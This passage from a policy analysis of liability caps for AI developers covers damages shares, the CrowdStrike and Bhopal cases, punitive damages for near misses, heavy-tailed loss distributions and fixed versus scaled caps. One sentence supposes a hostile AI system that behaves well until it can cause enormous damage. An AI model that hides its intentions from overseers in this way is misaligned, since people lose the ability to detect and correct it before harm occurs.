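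In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the host notes that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. Weil explains that tort awards for a death tend to be somewhat lower, largely because they leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim. If courts awarded $5 million for each of 1,000 deaths, the developer would owe $5 billion for a $10 billion harm, so λ would be 0.5 even without any problems of proof.

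Many victims never sue. Someone who loses an afternoon's work to an outage has too little at stake to hire a lawyer. Victims abroad may find that an American court dismisses their case and leaves them to sue in their own country, or that they cannot enforce their own court's judgment because the developer has few assets there. For some harms, nobody can sue at all. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with an election. He adds that a laboratory may drive its rivals to hurry by publishing details of its methods, but the victims of a rival's accident could not realistically sue the laboratory that published.

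Contracts reduce λ further for harms to a developer's own customers, who often agree to a limit on damages when they buy the product.

### What CrowdStrike may owe

CrowdStrike admitted that its update caused the July 2024 outage, so the case is a good test of the factors other than causation that lower λ. Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, says it lost about $500 million.

CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company should owe Delta less than $10 million (Fortune, 2024). According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the contract between the two companies will likely limit damages to single-digit millions. If CrowdStrike paid $10 million, λ for Delta's loss would be 0.02. At the same rate, CrowdStrike would owe $108 million for the Fortune 500's estimated loss of $5.4 billion. It did not have enough cash to cover the full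 loss, but $108 million was less than 3% of the cash it had at the time.

Delta is trying to avoid the limit by proving gross negligence, which Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse. A state judge let that claim proceed in May 2025. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) quotes her as noting Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also allowed claims for computer trespass and a narrower fraud claim. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) says that she let the airline pursue most of its case, although Transportation Today's headline makes the ruling sound like a defeat for Delta. If Delta wins on gross negligence and the limit no longer applies, λ for its losses could approach 1.

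Delta's passengers have done worse. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed a suit by stranded travelers, ruling that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims (Computer Weekly, *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*). The passengers were appealing in January 2026, and λ for their losses is zero unless they win.

Court records may omit some payments. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports an insurer's claim that third parties have already compensated United Airlines in full for its losses. The insurer wants to avoid paying United, so its claim needs proof. If there was a private settlement, though, λ could be higher than it appears from the lawsuits.

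Investors punished CrowdStrike much more severely than any court has so far. The company lost $25 billion of market value in 11 days, nearly five times the estimated loss to the Fortune 500. But by February 2025 its shares were trading above their pre-outage price.

### Bhopal

The Bhopal disaster shows how small λ can be even when thousands of people die. On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. Union Carbide, an American chemical manufacturer, owned just over half of the Indian company that owned the plant. India's government sued Union Carbide in New York on the victims' behalf, but in 1986 a federal judge sent the case to the Indian courts. India then demanded more than $3 billion, but settled in 1989 for $470 million.

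By October 2003, Indian officials had made awards for 15,310 deaths and 554,895 injuries. The settlement works out to about $820 per award. The families of the dead had received an average of about $2,200 each.

Any estimate of λ depends on the value placed on each life. At $100,000 each, the deaths alone come to about $1.5 billion, so λ was at most 0.31. At $10 million each, the figure American regulators currently use, they come to $153 billion, and λ was about 0.003. Counting the injuries would lower both estimates. Union Carbide had sales of about $9.5 billion in the year of the disaster, and the settlement did not come close to bankrupting it. A $1 billion liability cap would not have changed what the company paid.

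### Why λ may fall as the harm grows

Bhopal may be typical of very large harms. A local accident mostly injures people and property near its source, and the victims can sue in their own courts. A catastrophe spreads to other countries and through supply chains, so more of the loss is purely economic or falls on people abroad. The largest AI catastrophes are also more likely to involve a criminal deliberately trying to do as much damage as possible.

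Judges sometimes reject claims because there could be so many of them. Ramakrishnan notes that a court may find no duty of care if liability would have intolerable consequences for the community, and cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which California's highest court ruled that employers owe no duty to stop their workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. A developer whose model had helped someone start a pandemic would surely use this ruling in its defense.

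There is reason to expect λ to rise with the size of the harm instead, at least up to a point. A large disaster attracts investigators, prosecutors and good lawyers, and it justifies lawsuits that would cost too much after a small one. BP paid about $65 billion for Deepwater Horizon, partly because federal law made it pay clean-up costs and penalties as well as compensation for private losses. Most likely, λ rises from small harms to large, visible ones and falls again for global catastrophes.

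If λ halves whenever the harm doubles, L stays the same however large the harm becomes, and the courts have created their own liability cap. Suppose they would order a developer to pay $25 billion for either a $100 billion disaster or a $1 trillion disaster. A firm with $50 billion could pay that amount, and a $40 billion statutory cap would not reduce it, but liability would give the firm no reason to prevent the smaller disaster from becoming the larger one.

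### The case against charging for everything

Legislators could raise λ by giving victims a new federal right to sue, as the CLAIM Act would, or by removing the need to prove fault, as the Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would. Ramakrishnan and Geistfeld both doubt that developers should pay for all the harm they cause.

Ramakrishnan mainly worries that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. Suppose a medical chatbot saves many lives but sometimes makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis. If the developer has to pay for every such mistake and receives little for the lives saved, it will make the chatbot refuse too many questions. Weil would solve this with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan points out that a developer with a large general subsidy would still save money each time its model refused to answer such a question. Only subsidies for specific capabilities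 would help, and officials would struggle to design thousands of them.

Geistfeld objects to wider liability because of the cost of insurance. Many victims already have health insurance, so a developer's liability policy would cover some of the same losses, and customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. Wider liability could therefore leave people worse off even if it made AI safer. The argument is good for everyday injuries but weaker for catastrophes, where preventing the harm matters far more than the cost of processing claims.

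### Harms too large for any judgment

For some disasters, no reform of ordinary damages would help. Nobody could sue after human extinction or collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Weil also includes disasters that leave the courts working but bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance. His example is a million deaths, which at $10 million each would be a harm of $10 trillion.

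His remedy is the punitive damages described earlier, which courts would award in near misses (smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse). A court would estimate the uninsurable risk that the developer took and ask how much the steps needed to prevent this kind of accident would also have reduced that risk. The greater the reduction, the more the court would add to the award.

The punitive damages for each near miss depend on how common near misses are. If N near misses occur for every catastrophe that does U of harm, the developer should pay U/N for each one, on top of ordinary damages. For a $1 trillion catastrophe with 100 near misses, that is $10 billion per near miss. If the catastrophe has a 0.01% chance of happening each year, a near miss has a 1% chance, so the developer would expect to pay $100 million a year in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from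 the catastrophe. Without punitive damages, a developer that could pay at most $50 billion would expect to pay $5 million a year for the catastrophe.

This plan fails if the cap is lower than the charge for a near miss. The table shows what share of the expected cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe the $50 billion firm would pay through near misses. It assumes that ordinary damages are negligible and that the cap covers punitive damages.

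| Near misses per catastrophe | Charge for each | No cap | $10 billion cap | $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | $10 billion | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | $100 billion | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Under Weil's plan, most of the deterrence comes from punitive damages for accidents that the firm survives, and a low cap blocks those damages. Legislators who like his plan could exempt punitive damages from the cap.

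### Would judges and juries make it work?

Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. Weil's plan also faces a constitutional obstacle, because due process limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. In Weil's drug-trial example, punitive damages are $2 billion for $10 million of harm, a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the court could add only $90 million, less than 5% of the amount he wants.

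Weil acknowledges both limits and says that judges would have to decide how they apply. A legislature could relax the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit. Supporters of the plan have one useful precedent in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensatory award, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. The case resembles a near miss, although TXO acted in bad faith and the Court has since become stricter about punitive damages.

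The recklessness requirement also discourages developers from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that tests its product and records the risks gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew about them. Weil would have juries ask what risk the developer should have recognized, which would make ignorance a poor defense. But that would be hard to prove, because few outsiders understand the technology.

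Trout doubts that courts could estimate the risk at all. He expects their figures to be improvised and to vary widely, and suspects that developers would respond by spending money on lawyers rather than on safety. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts. He says they would need to decide only what risk this developer should have seen in this system, not how likely AI is to destroy humanity, and the accident itself would give them some evidence. He argues that even large errors in individual awards are acceptable as long as awards are not too high or too low on average.

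That reply is sound for a firm that can pay any award, but a cap undermines it. Suppose the right charge is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion. The average award is correct. A $10 billion cap removes the overestimate but not the underestimate, so the firm pays either $2 billion or $10 billion, an average of $6 billion.

Trout also thinks that suitable near misses might be hard to find, and Weil largely concedes this. An AI system that was hostile and patient enough could behave well until it was able to do enormous damage, leaving no smaller accidents for anyone to sue over. If suitable near misses are rare, Weil says, governments may have to consider requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines.

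## How much expected liability does a cap remove when losses are heavy-tailed?

A cap saves a developer money only when the developer's payable liability, L, exceeds the cap, K, so the effect depends on how often accidents that large happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare, very large losses make up much of the expected total. Epidemics are distributed this way, and the worst one in a century can kill more people than all the others combined, whereas no single car crash costs as much as all the others in a year. If AI losses are also heavy-tailed, a cap that rarely applies can still remove much of what a developer expects to pay.

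### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, or power law. Among incidents with a liability of at least m, the chance that the liability exceeds some larger amount, h, is

P(L > h) = (m/h)^α.

The tail index, α, determines how fast the chance of exceeding a given liability falls as the amount rises. A lower α means a slower fall and so a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, a liability above $10 billion is about 32 times as rare as one above $1 billion. If α is 1, it is ten times as rare, and if α is 0.7, only five times.

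The firm pays its liability up to a ceiling, c, which is the smaller of its assets, A, and the cap. Its expected payment is again the sum of the chances of losing each dollar below the ceiling. It always loses the first m dollars, and it loses each later dollar with probability (m/h)^α. Adding these up from m to c gives an expected payment per incident of

m(1 + ln(c/m)) if α = 1, and

m(1 + ((c/m)^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α)) otherwise,

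where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose m is $1 billion, the firm has $100 billion to lose, and Congress sets a $10 billion cap.

| Tail index, α | Chance that liability exceeds $10 billion | Expected payment, no cap | Expected payment, $10 billion cap | Share removed by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2% | $2.80 billion | $2.37 billion | 15.4% |
| 1 | 10% | $5.61 billion | $3.30 billion | 41.1% |
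| 0.7 | 20% | $10.94 billion | $4.32 billion | 60.5% |

When α is 1, the cap reduces the firm's payment in only one incident in ten, but it removes 41% of what the firm expects to pay.

A $200 billion cap would remove no expected liability in any row, because the firm has only $100 billion to pay with. A heavier tail puts more of the harm above $200 billion, but the firm couldn't have paid for that harm even without a cap.

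The share removed also depends on how rich the firm is. With α at 1, the $10 billion cap reduces the expected payment by 17% for a firm with $20 billion to lose and by 58% for a firm with $1 trillion. These figures leave out incidents below $1 billion, which the cap does not affect. If smaller incidents cost the $100 billion firm another $2 billion for every incident above that size, the cap would remove 30% of its total expected payments instead of 41%.

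### What insolvency removes and what the cap removes

When α is 1, each tenfold range of liability contributes the same amount to the expected total. The table includes liabilities up to $10 trillion.

| Layer of liability | Expected value per incident | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $1.0 billion | The firm |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $2.3 billion | The firm |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $2.3 billion | The firm without the cap, victims with it |
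| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $2.3 billion | Victims |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $2.3 billion | Victims |

Expected liability is $10.2 billion per incident. Insolvency removes $4.6 billion of that, because the firm cannot pay anything above $100 billion. The cap removes another $2.3 billion and leaves the firm expecting to pay $3.3 billion. A critic who compared this capped payment with the full $10.2 billion would attribute the whole $6.9 billion reduction to the cap, three times its real effect.

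Whether insolvency or the cap removes more expected liability depends on α. If α is 1.5, insolvency removes $0.18 billion and the cap removes $0.43 billion. If α is 0.7, which means a heavier tail, insolvency removes almost $40 billion and the cap another $6.6 billion. A heavier tail therefore makes a low cap more damaging, but it worsens the judgment-proof problem even more.

### Tail indices for other disasters

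The best cyber data in dollars come from *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021). Of more than 132,000 incidents recorded by the data company Advisen between 2008 and 2020, only 3,792 had both a known loss and enough information about the affected company. Malavasi and colleagues applied the Hill estimator, which infers the index from how far the largest losses exceed a chosen threshold, and found values below 1 for most kinds of incident and most industries. The median malicious data breach cost $530,000, while the average cost about $25 million. Most of these losses are far below $1 billion, so using the index for catastrophes assumes that the pattern continues well beyond most of the data.

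*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two earlier studies that estimated the tail index of cyber losses at between 0.6 and 0.7. It also cites a study of banks' operational losses that estimated indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two were low enough to rule out an index of 1 with 95% confidence.

Those cyber data mostly concern losses at single companies. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked for events that hit several companies at once, which are closer to what an AI failure might do. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. Because claims do not show the full economic loss, they measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from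 each year. They report a probability density exponent of 1.74, which is α plus one, so α is 0.74.

They extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in the data, which they equate to a loss of about $200 billion, would happen once in 206 years on average. The standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years, so it is little more than a guess. The number of victims is also an imperfect measure of cost. CrowdStrike's outage was the costliest of the four largest events but ranked third by victims.

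*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the dollar cost of 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014, counting each death as $6 million. It puts α at about 0.55 for accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) put the exponent at 0.7 and compared the record with the industry's engineering risk analyses, in which losses above $1 billion almost never happen. AI developers' own safety analyses may similarly understate the worst losses.

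Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Their estimate, based on the roughly 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000, corresponds to an α of about 0.62. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so α could be above or below 1.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution could fit the data equally well. A lognormal distribution can look like a power law over a wide range, but its tail eventually falls faster. Corral also found that the fitted α kept rising as he raised the threshold for inclusion, as expected from lognormal data. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution for cyber events either.

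Terrorism has a lighter tail. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) examined attacks since 1968 and fitted a power law to the 547 that killed at least 12 people. They estimated an α of 1.38, with a standard error of 0.06, and rejected the lognormal.

The last column below applies each index to the firm with $100 billion to lose and a $10 billion cap.

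| Harm | Source | Measure of size | α | Share of expected payment the cap would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Wheatley and colleagues | Dollars | 0.55 | 69% |
| Epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths | 0.62 | 65% |
| Cyber events with several victims | Henderson and colleagues | Victims | 0.74 | 58% |
| Cyber losses at companies | Malavasi and colleagues | Dollars | Mostly below 1 | Mostly above 41% |
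| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and colleagues | Deaths | 1.38 | 20% |

These indices describe harm, but a cap applies to liability. If courts impose liability for the same share of the harm, λ, at every size, liability has the same index as harm. If λ falls as the harm grows, liability has a lighter tail and the cap removes less than the table suggests. Where harm is counted in deaths or victims, the cost of each may also change with the size of the disaster.

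### What the AI record can tell us

There appears to be no published tail index for AI losses, although many incidents have been recorded. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents from several databases and records the type of risk, who was harmed and which companies supplied or used the system.

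Neither count gives the size of the losses. The MIT AI Incident Tracker comes closer, because it rates the severity of ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5. But *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that this scale is ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2, but the ratings do not show whether it is twice or a thousand times as bad. A tail index depends on those ratios. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes recording severity and economic harm for each incident, which would help if the entries were in dollars.

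The known losses vary widely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* starts with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, costing the airline a few hundred dollars. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits that might each settle for millions or tens of millions. The largest known payment, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, did not involve an accident.

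These cases are a handful of lawsuits that made the news, so a trend fitted to them would be unreliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that people systematically under-report AI harms and that the number of recorded incidents depends on how each database collects them. Insurers cannot yet supply the missing data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) based its loss sizes on scenarios because no systematic claims history exists for AI agents.

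Even dollar estimates can be unreliable. For the CrowdStrike outage, Henderson and colleagues use a total of $1.7 billion, Parametrix estimates $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 alone, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts American losses in the tens of billions.

Even with good measurements, a precise estimate of the index would require many large losses. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. AI appears to have caused no accidents with liabilities above $1 billion so far. If it had caused 25 and the estimated index were 1, the 95% range would still run from about 0.6 to 1.4, and the $10 billion cap might remove anywhere from 19% to 67% of the $100 billion firm's expected payment.

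AI is also changing too fast for past losses to be a good guide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though it describes the data as too noisy for strong conclusions. The largest losses grew over the same period, and the paper warns that losses "could become heavy-tailed". If so, an index based on 2022 chatbots would understate how much expected liability a cap removes for 2026 agents.

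An alternative is to borrow a tail index from a similar risk. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting with the losses from an older technology, such as warehouse robots, and adding a small chance of an extreme failure with a heavy-tailed loss. Experts would choose that chance and the weight of the tail, then revise both as data arrived. This is a reasonable way to test a proposed cap against different assumptions, but it does not measure how heavy the tail is.

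### Why 41% less liability is not 41% less deterrence

A cap that removes 41% of a firm's expected liability weakens its incentive for care by 41% only if care reduces the probability of accidents of every size by the same proportion. In that case, expected liability is the probability of an accident times the expected payment per accident, and care changes only the probability. The cap cuts the expected payment by 41%, so the firm saves 41% less from any given reduction in the probability.

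Most safety measures reduce only some kinds of harm. A filter that catches bad financial advice does not stop someone from building a biological weapon, and tighter security around model weights does not stop a chatbot from promising a refund the company doesn't offer. The table shows how much different measures would save the $100 billion firm when α is 1.

| Safety measure | Saving per incident, no cap | Saving per incident, $10 billion cap | Fall in the incentive |
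|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the number of incidents of every size | $2.80 billion | $1.65 billion | 41% |
| Halves those below $10 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.15 billion | 0% |
| Halves those between $10 billion and $100 billion | $1.15 billion | $0.45 billion | 61% |
| Halves those above $100 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.05 billion | 90% |
| Stops any incident from growing past $10 billion | $2.30 billion | $0 | 100% |

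The cap does not affect the incentive to prevent smaller incidents, but it removes nine-tenths of the incentive to prevent the largest ones. A developer with a fixed safety budget would therefore have reason to move money from biosecurity to customer complaints. A regulator who watched only total spending would miss the shift, since the total might hardly change.

The 41% figure is also a poor guide to how much the firm will cut its spending on care. Suppose every $200 million spent on care halves the chance of an incident of any size, and the firm would face a 20% annual chance of an incident if it spent nothing. It spends about $392 million without the cap and $239 million with it, a fall of 39%. If the initial chance is 10%, its spending falls from $192 million to $39 million, or 80%. In both cases, the cap raises the annual chance of an incident from 5.1% to 8.7%.

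The nuclear record suggests that real safety improvements can be this uneven. Wheatley and colleagues found that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. They suggest that better training, simulators and emergency procedures suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. More complete reporting of small accidents may explain part of the fall in the median.

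This pattern is weak evidence that liability caps led operators to neglect the worst accidents, because the data mix countries with different liability laws and engineers have seen similar results in other complex systems. It is better evidence that a safety program can succeed by most measures while leaving the main source of expected harm in place.

Trout claims that a cap far above $200 billion would produce no more care. He argues that safety spending on heavy-tailed risks probably responds little to the amount at stake. But the heavier the tail (the lower α), the more a higher cap adds to a firm's expected payment, which is a reason to expect more care. For a firm with at least $1 trillion to lose, raising the cap from $200 billion to $1 trillion increases the expected payment by 3% if α is 1.5, by 26% if α is 1, and by 72% if α is 0.7.

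### Large losses may have different causes

Small, frequent AI losses are a poor basis for forecasting rare, catastrophic ones. A pandemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help, for example, has little in common with a chatbot's mistake. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a less exotic case, in which a widely used model fails and every business that relies on it has a loss at the same moment. Such a failure would be very hard to predict from records of losses that affected one customer at a time.

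The evidence from other fields is mixed. Clauset and colleagues found that the largest terrorist attacks, including September 11, fit the same distribution as smaller ones. But *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) notes that the distribution's exponent differs by weapon type, so a new weapon could change the overall tail.

In nuclear power, the worst accidents seem to form a separate group. Wheatley and colleagues found that the four largest releases of radiation, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, were far larger than expected from the pattern of smaller releases. They call such events "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point an accident becomes uncontrollable. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. The radiation finding rests on only four events,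 and the evidence is weaker for damage in dollars.

This objection is a good reason not to extrapolate from small AI incidents, but it does not support a low cap. The cap's effect depends only on the chance that liability exceeds each amount between K and A, whatever the cause, so disasters larger than A count too. Suppose ordinary incidents have an α of 1.5, so the $10 billion cap removes 15% of the $100 billion firm's expected payment. If one incident in 100 is instead a different kind of disaster that always costs more than $100 billion, the cap removes 35%. A record of 100 past incidents would have a 37% chance of containing no such disaster, and anyone who fitted a curve to a record without one would badly underestimate the cap's effect.

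### Averages that do not settle down

If α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has no finite mean. The average of past losses does not converge, because eventually a new disaster outweighs all the earlier ones. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) warns that, for pandemics, the mean is so far into the tail that people almost never observe it, and recommends forecasting other quantities. One might conclude that "expected liability" is meaningless for such risks.

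Real harms have limits, so the infinite mean is a feature of the model. Cirillo and Taleb point out that no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. With that limit, they estimated that epidemics killing more than 200,000 people cause 20.1 million deaths on average, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the historical record. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions the cruder method of cutting the distribution off at a chosen level.

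Because of insolvency, the $100 billion firm never pays more than $100 billion itself, so its expected payment is finite for every α, and the share that a cap removes can be calculated. The main uncertainty is the value of α. A firm may care less about its expected payment than about its chance of ruin, since it is unlikely to have enough large accidents for its losses to average out. With α at 1, the $100 billion firm has a 1% chance of losing everything in each incident, and the $10 billion cap reduces that chance to zero.

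Society's expected loss is much less certain because it depends on the largest disaster counted. Wheatley and colleagues put average nuclear damage at about $1.5 billion a year if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and at $5.5 billion if an accident could be ten times as bad. For the AI developer with an α of 0.7, raising the largest loss counted from $10 trillion to $100 trillion increases expected liability per incident from about $50 billion to $103 billion. In either case, the firm would expect to pay $10.9 billion without the cap and $4.3 billion with it.

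## Should a cap be a fixed sum or grow with the firm?

A fixed cap removes a much larger share of a rich firm's expected payments than of a poor firm's. A legislature could instead tie the cap to the size of the firm, so that a richer developer owes more before the cap protects it. Lawmakers have used both methods in other dangerous industries, sometimes in the same statute.

### How other industries set their limits

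The liability limit for an accident at a large American nuclear plant is about $16.3 billion, and it depends on how many reactors the country has. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 large reactors pay equal shares of the rest, up to $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. Congress would decide whether to pay for damages above the limit.

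The owner of the reactor that fails pays the same charge per reactor as every other owner. A company whose only reactor failed would lose the reactor and owe at most $166 million, about 1% of the shared layer. It could spread the payment over roughly seven years because the law limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor a year. A company with 20 reactors would owe up to $3.3 billion wherever the accident happened. The charge therefore grows with the firm, but it gives an owner no more reason to prevent an accident at its own plant than at a rival's.

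The shared charge gives owners a reason to police one another, and they do. Trout reports that the industry's self-regulatory body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking warnings he had ignored to the board and the federal regulator. But Trout attributes this to the industry's fragile reputation and the threat of regulation, and doesn't mention the shared charge.

The Oil Pollution Act sets a tanker's liability limit according to its size but caps damages from an offshore rig at a fixed sum. Under the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, the limit for a large double-hulled tanker is $1,900 per gross ton or $16 million, whichever is higher. For a large single-hulled tanker, which spills more easily, it is $3,000 per ton or $22 million. A 100,000-ton tanker would have a limit of $190 million with two hulls and $300 million with one, before the Coast Guard's inflation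 adjustments. An offshore rig's owner owes the whole cost of the clean-up plus damages up to a fixed maximum, which BOEM (2023), the federal offshore energy agency, raised to $167.8 million.

A polluter loses these limits if gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, even if a contractor was to blame. It also loses them if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help clean it up.

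American shipping law has an older limit for other accidents, usually the value of the ship and its earnings from the voyage. Courts value the ship after the accident, so the limit can be very low if it sinks. The owner of the *Titanic* argued that it owed no more than about $92,000, the value of the surviving lifeboats plus fares and freight charges, against claims of about $16 million. It settled for $664,000. Congress later added a minimum for deaths and injuries, which is $420 per ton according to the text on govinfo. Tonnage is a better measure than the ship's value after an accident because it doesn't fall when the ship sinks.

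The rules for rocket launches come closest to a limit that depends on danger. For each license, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss to outsiders with at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. The launch company must insure that amount, up to $500 million. Congress provided for the government to pay claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The company is liable for anything above both amounts, so the estimate determines how much insurance it must buy but does not cap what it owes.

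The EU AI Act ties its maximum fines to the size of the firm. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for banned uses of AI is 7% or €35 million. These fines go to public authorities and don't cap the damages victims can sue for. The EU has moved away from caps on damages. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items at €70 million or more.

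### How quickly a fixed cap ages

When legislatures adjust a fixed cap, they usually adjust it for inflation. Congress set the nuclear charge at $63 million per reactor in 1988, according to the Federal Register's *Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations and Elimination of Antitrust Reviews* (2005). The law requires an inflation adjustment at least every five years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) raised the charge from $131 million to $158 million.

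The total also depends on the number of reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2018) put it at $12.8 billion when 102 reactors contributed. Each closure now reduces what victims could collect by $166 million, although an accident at another plant would do as much harm as before.

A cap can go unadjusted for inflation even when the law requires adjustment. The Oil Pollution Act has always required the president to raise its limits at least every three years if prices rise significantly. Yet when BP's well blew out in 2010, the offshore limit was still the $75 million Congress set in 1990, though consumer prices had risen by about two-thirds. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* now calls such increases necessary "to preserve the deterrent effect" of the law.

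Inflation is almost irrelevant to a cap for AI developers, because they can grow much faster than prices. The offshore limit slightly more than doubled between 1990 and 2023, while Anthropic's valuation rose 24-fold in 20 months, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November 2026.

Suppose Congress had passed a $400 billion cap in the spring of 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The cap would have exceeded everything that the owners of OpenAI or Anthropic could lose, and its supporters could have called it harmless with some justification. By November 2026 it would have equaled 47% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation and 27% of Anthropic's, so the law would have become weaker without being amended.

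If a fixed cap starts at q times a firm's assets and those assets multiply by g each year, they reach the cap after ln q / ln g years, and the cap then starts to protect the firm. For a laboratory whose assets double every year, this takes 19 months if the cap starts at three times its assets and 40 months if it starts at ten times. Congress most recently extended Price-Anderson by 40 years, to the end of 2065. A fixed cap for AI would need a much shorter term.

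### A $20 billion cap and a 20% cap

Instead of a fixed sum, the cap could be a share of the firm's assets at risk, A. The table compares the expected payment per incident under a $20 billion cap and under a cap of 20% of A. It uses the same Pareto distribution as before, with α at 1 and a minimum liability of $1 billion.

| Assets at risk | No cap | $20 billion cap | Share removed | 20% cap | Share removed |
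|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3.30 billion | $3.30 billion | 0% | $1.69 billion | 49% |
| $100 billion | $5.61 billion | $4.00 billion | 29% | $4.00 billion | 29% |
| $1 trillion | $7.91 billion | $4.00 billion | 49% | $6.30 billion | 20% |

The two caps are identical for the firm with $100 billion. The fixed cap weakens deterrence at richer firms, and the scaled cap weakens it at poorer ones.

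The scaled cap of 20% saves all three firms the same $1.61 billion per incident. When α is 1, every fivefold range of liability adds the same amount to the expected total, and the scaled cap removes the top fivefold range, from 20% to 100% of what a firm could pay. That is half of the poorest firm's expected payment, because that firm could pay so little to begin with. A heavier tail makes both caps worse, but the pattern is the same. When α is 0.7, the fixed cap removes 0%, 46% and 76% of the expected payment, from the poorest firm to the richest, and the scaled cap removes 59%, 46% and 42%.

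A 20% cap makes every firm behave like an uncapped firm a fifth of its size. In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident, a strictly liable developer spends nothing on safety unless it has at least $20 billion to lose, and it spends the efficient $0.5 billion only if it has at least $75 billion to lose. The 20% cap raises these thresholds to $100 billion and $375 billion. The developer with $50 billion would stop spending on safety, and its chance of an accident would double to 2%. If we use net assets as a rough measure of A, Alphabet and Amazon would still take efficient care, while Microsoft and Meta would cut their safety spending to $0.2 billion. Under a fixed $20 billion cap, none of the four would spend more than $0.2 billion.

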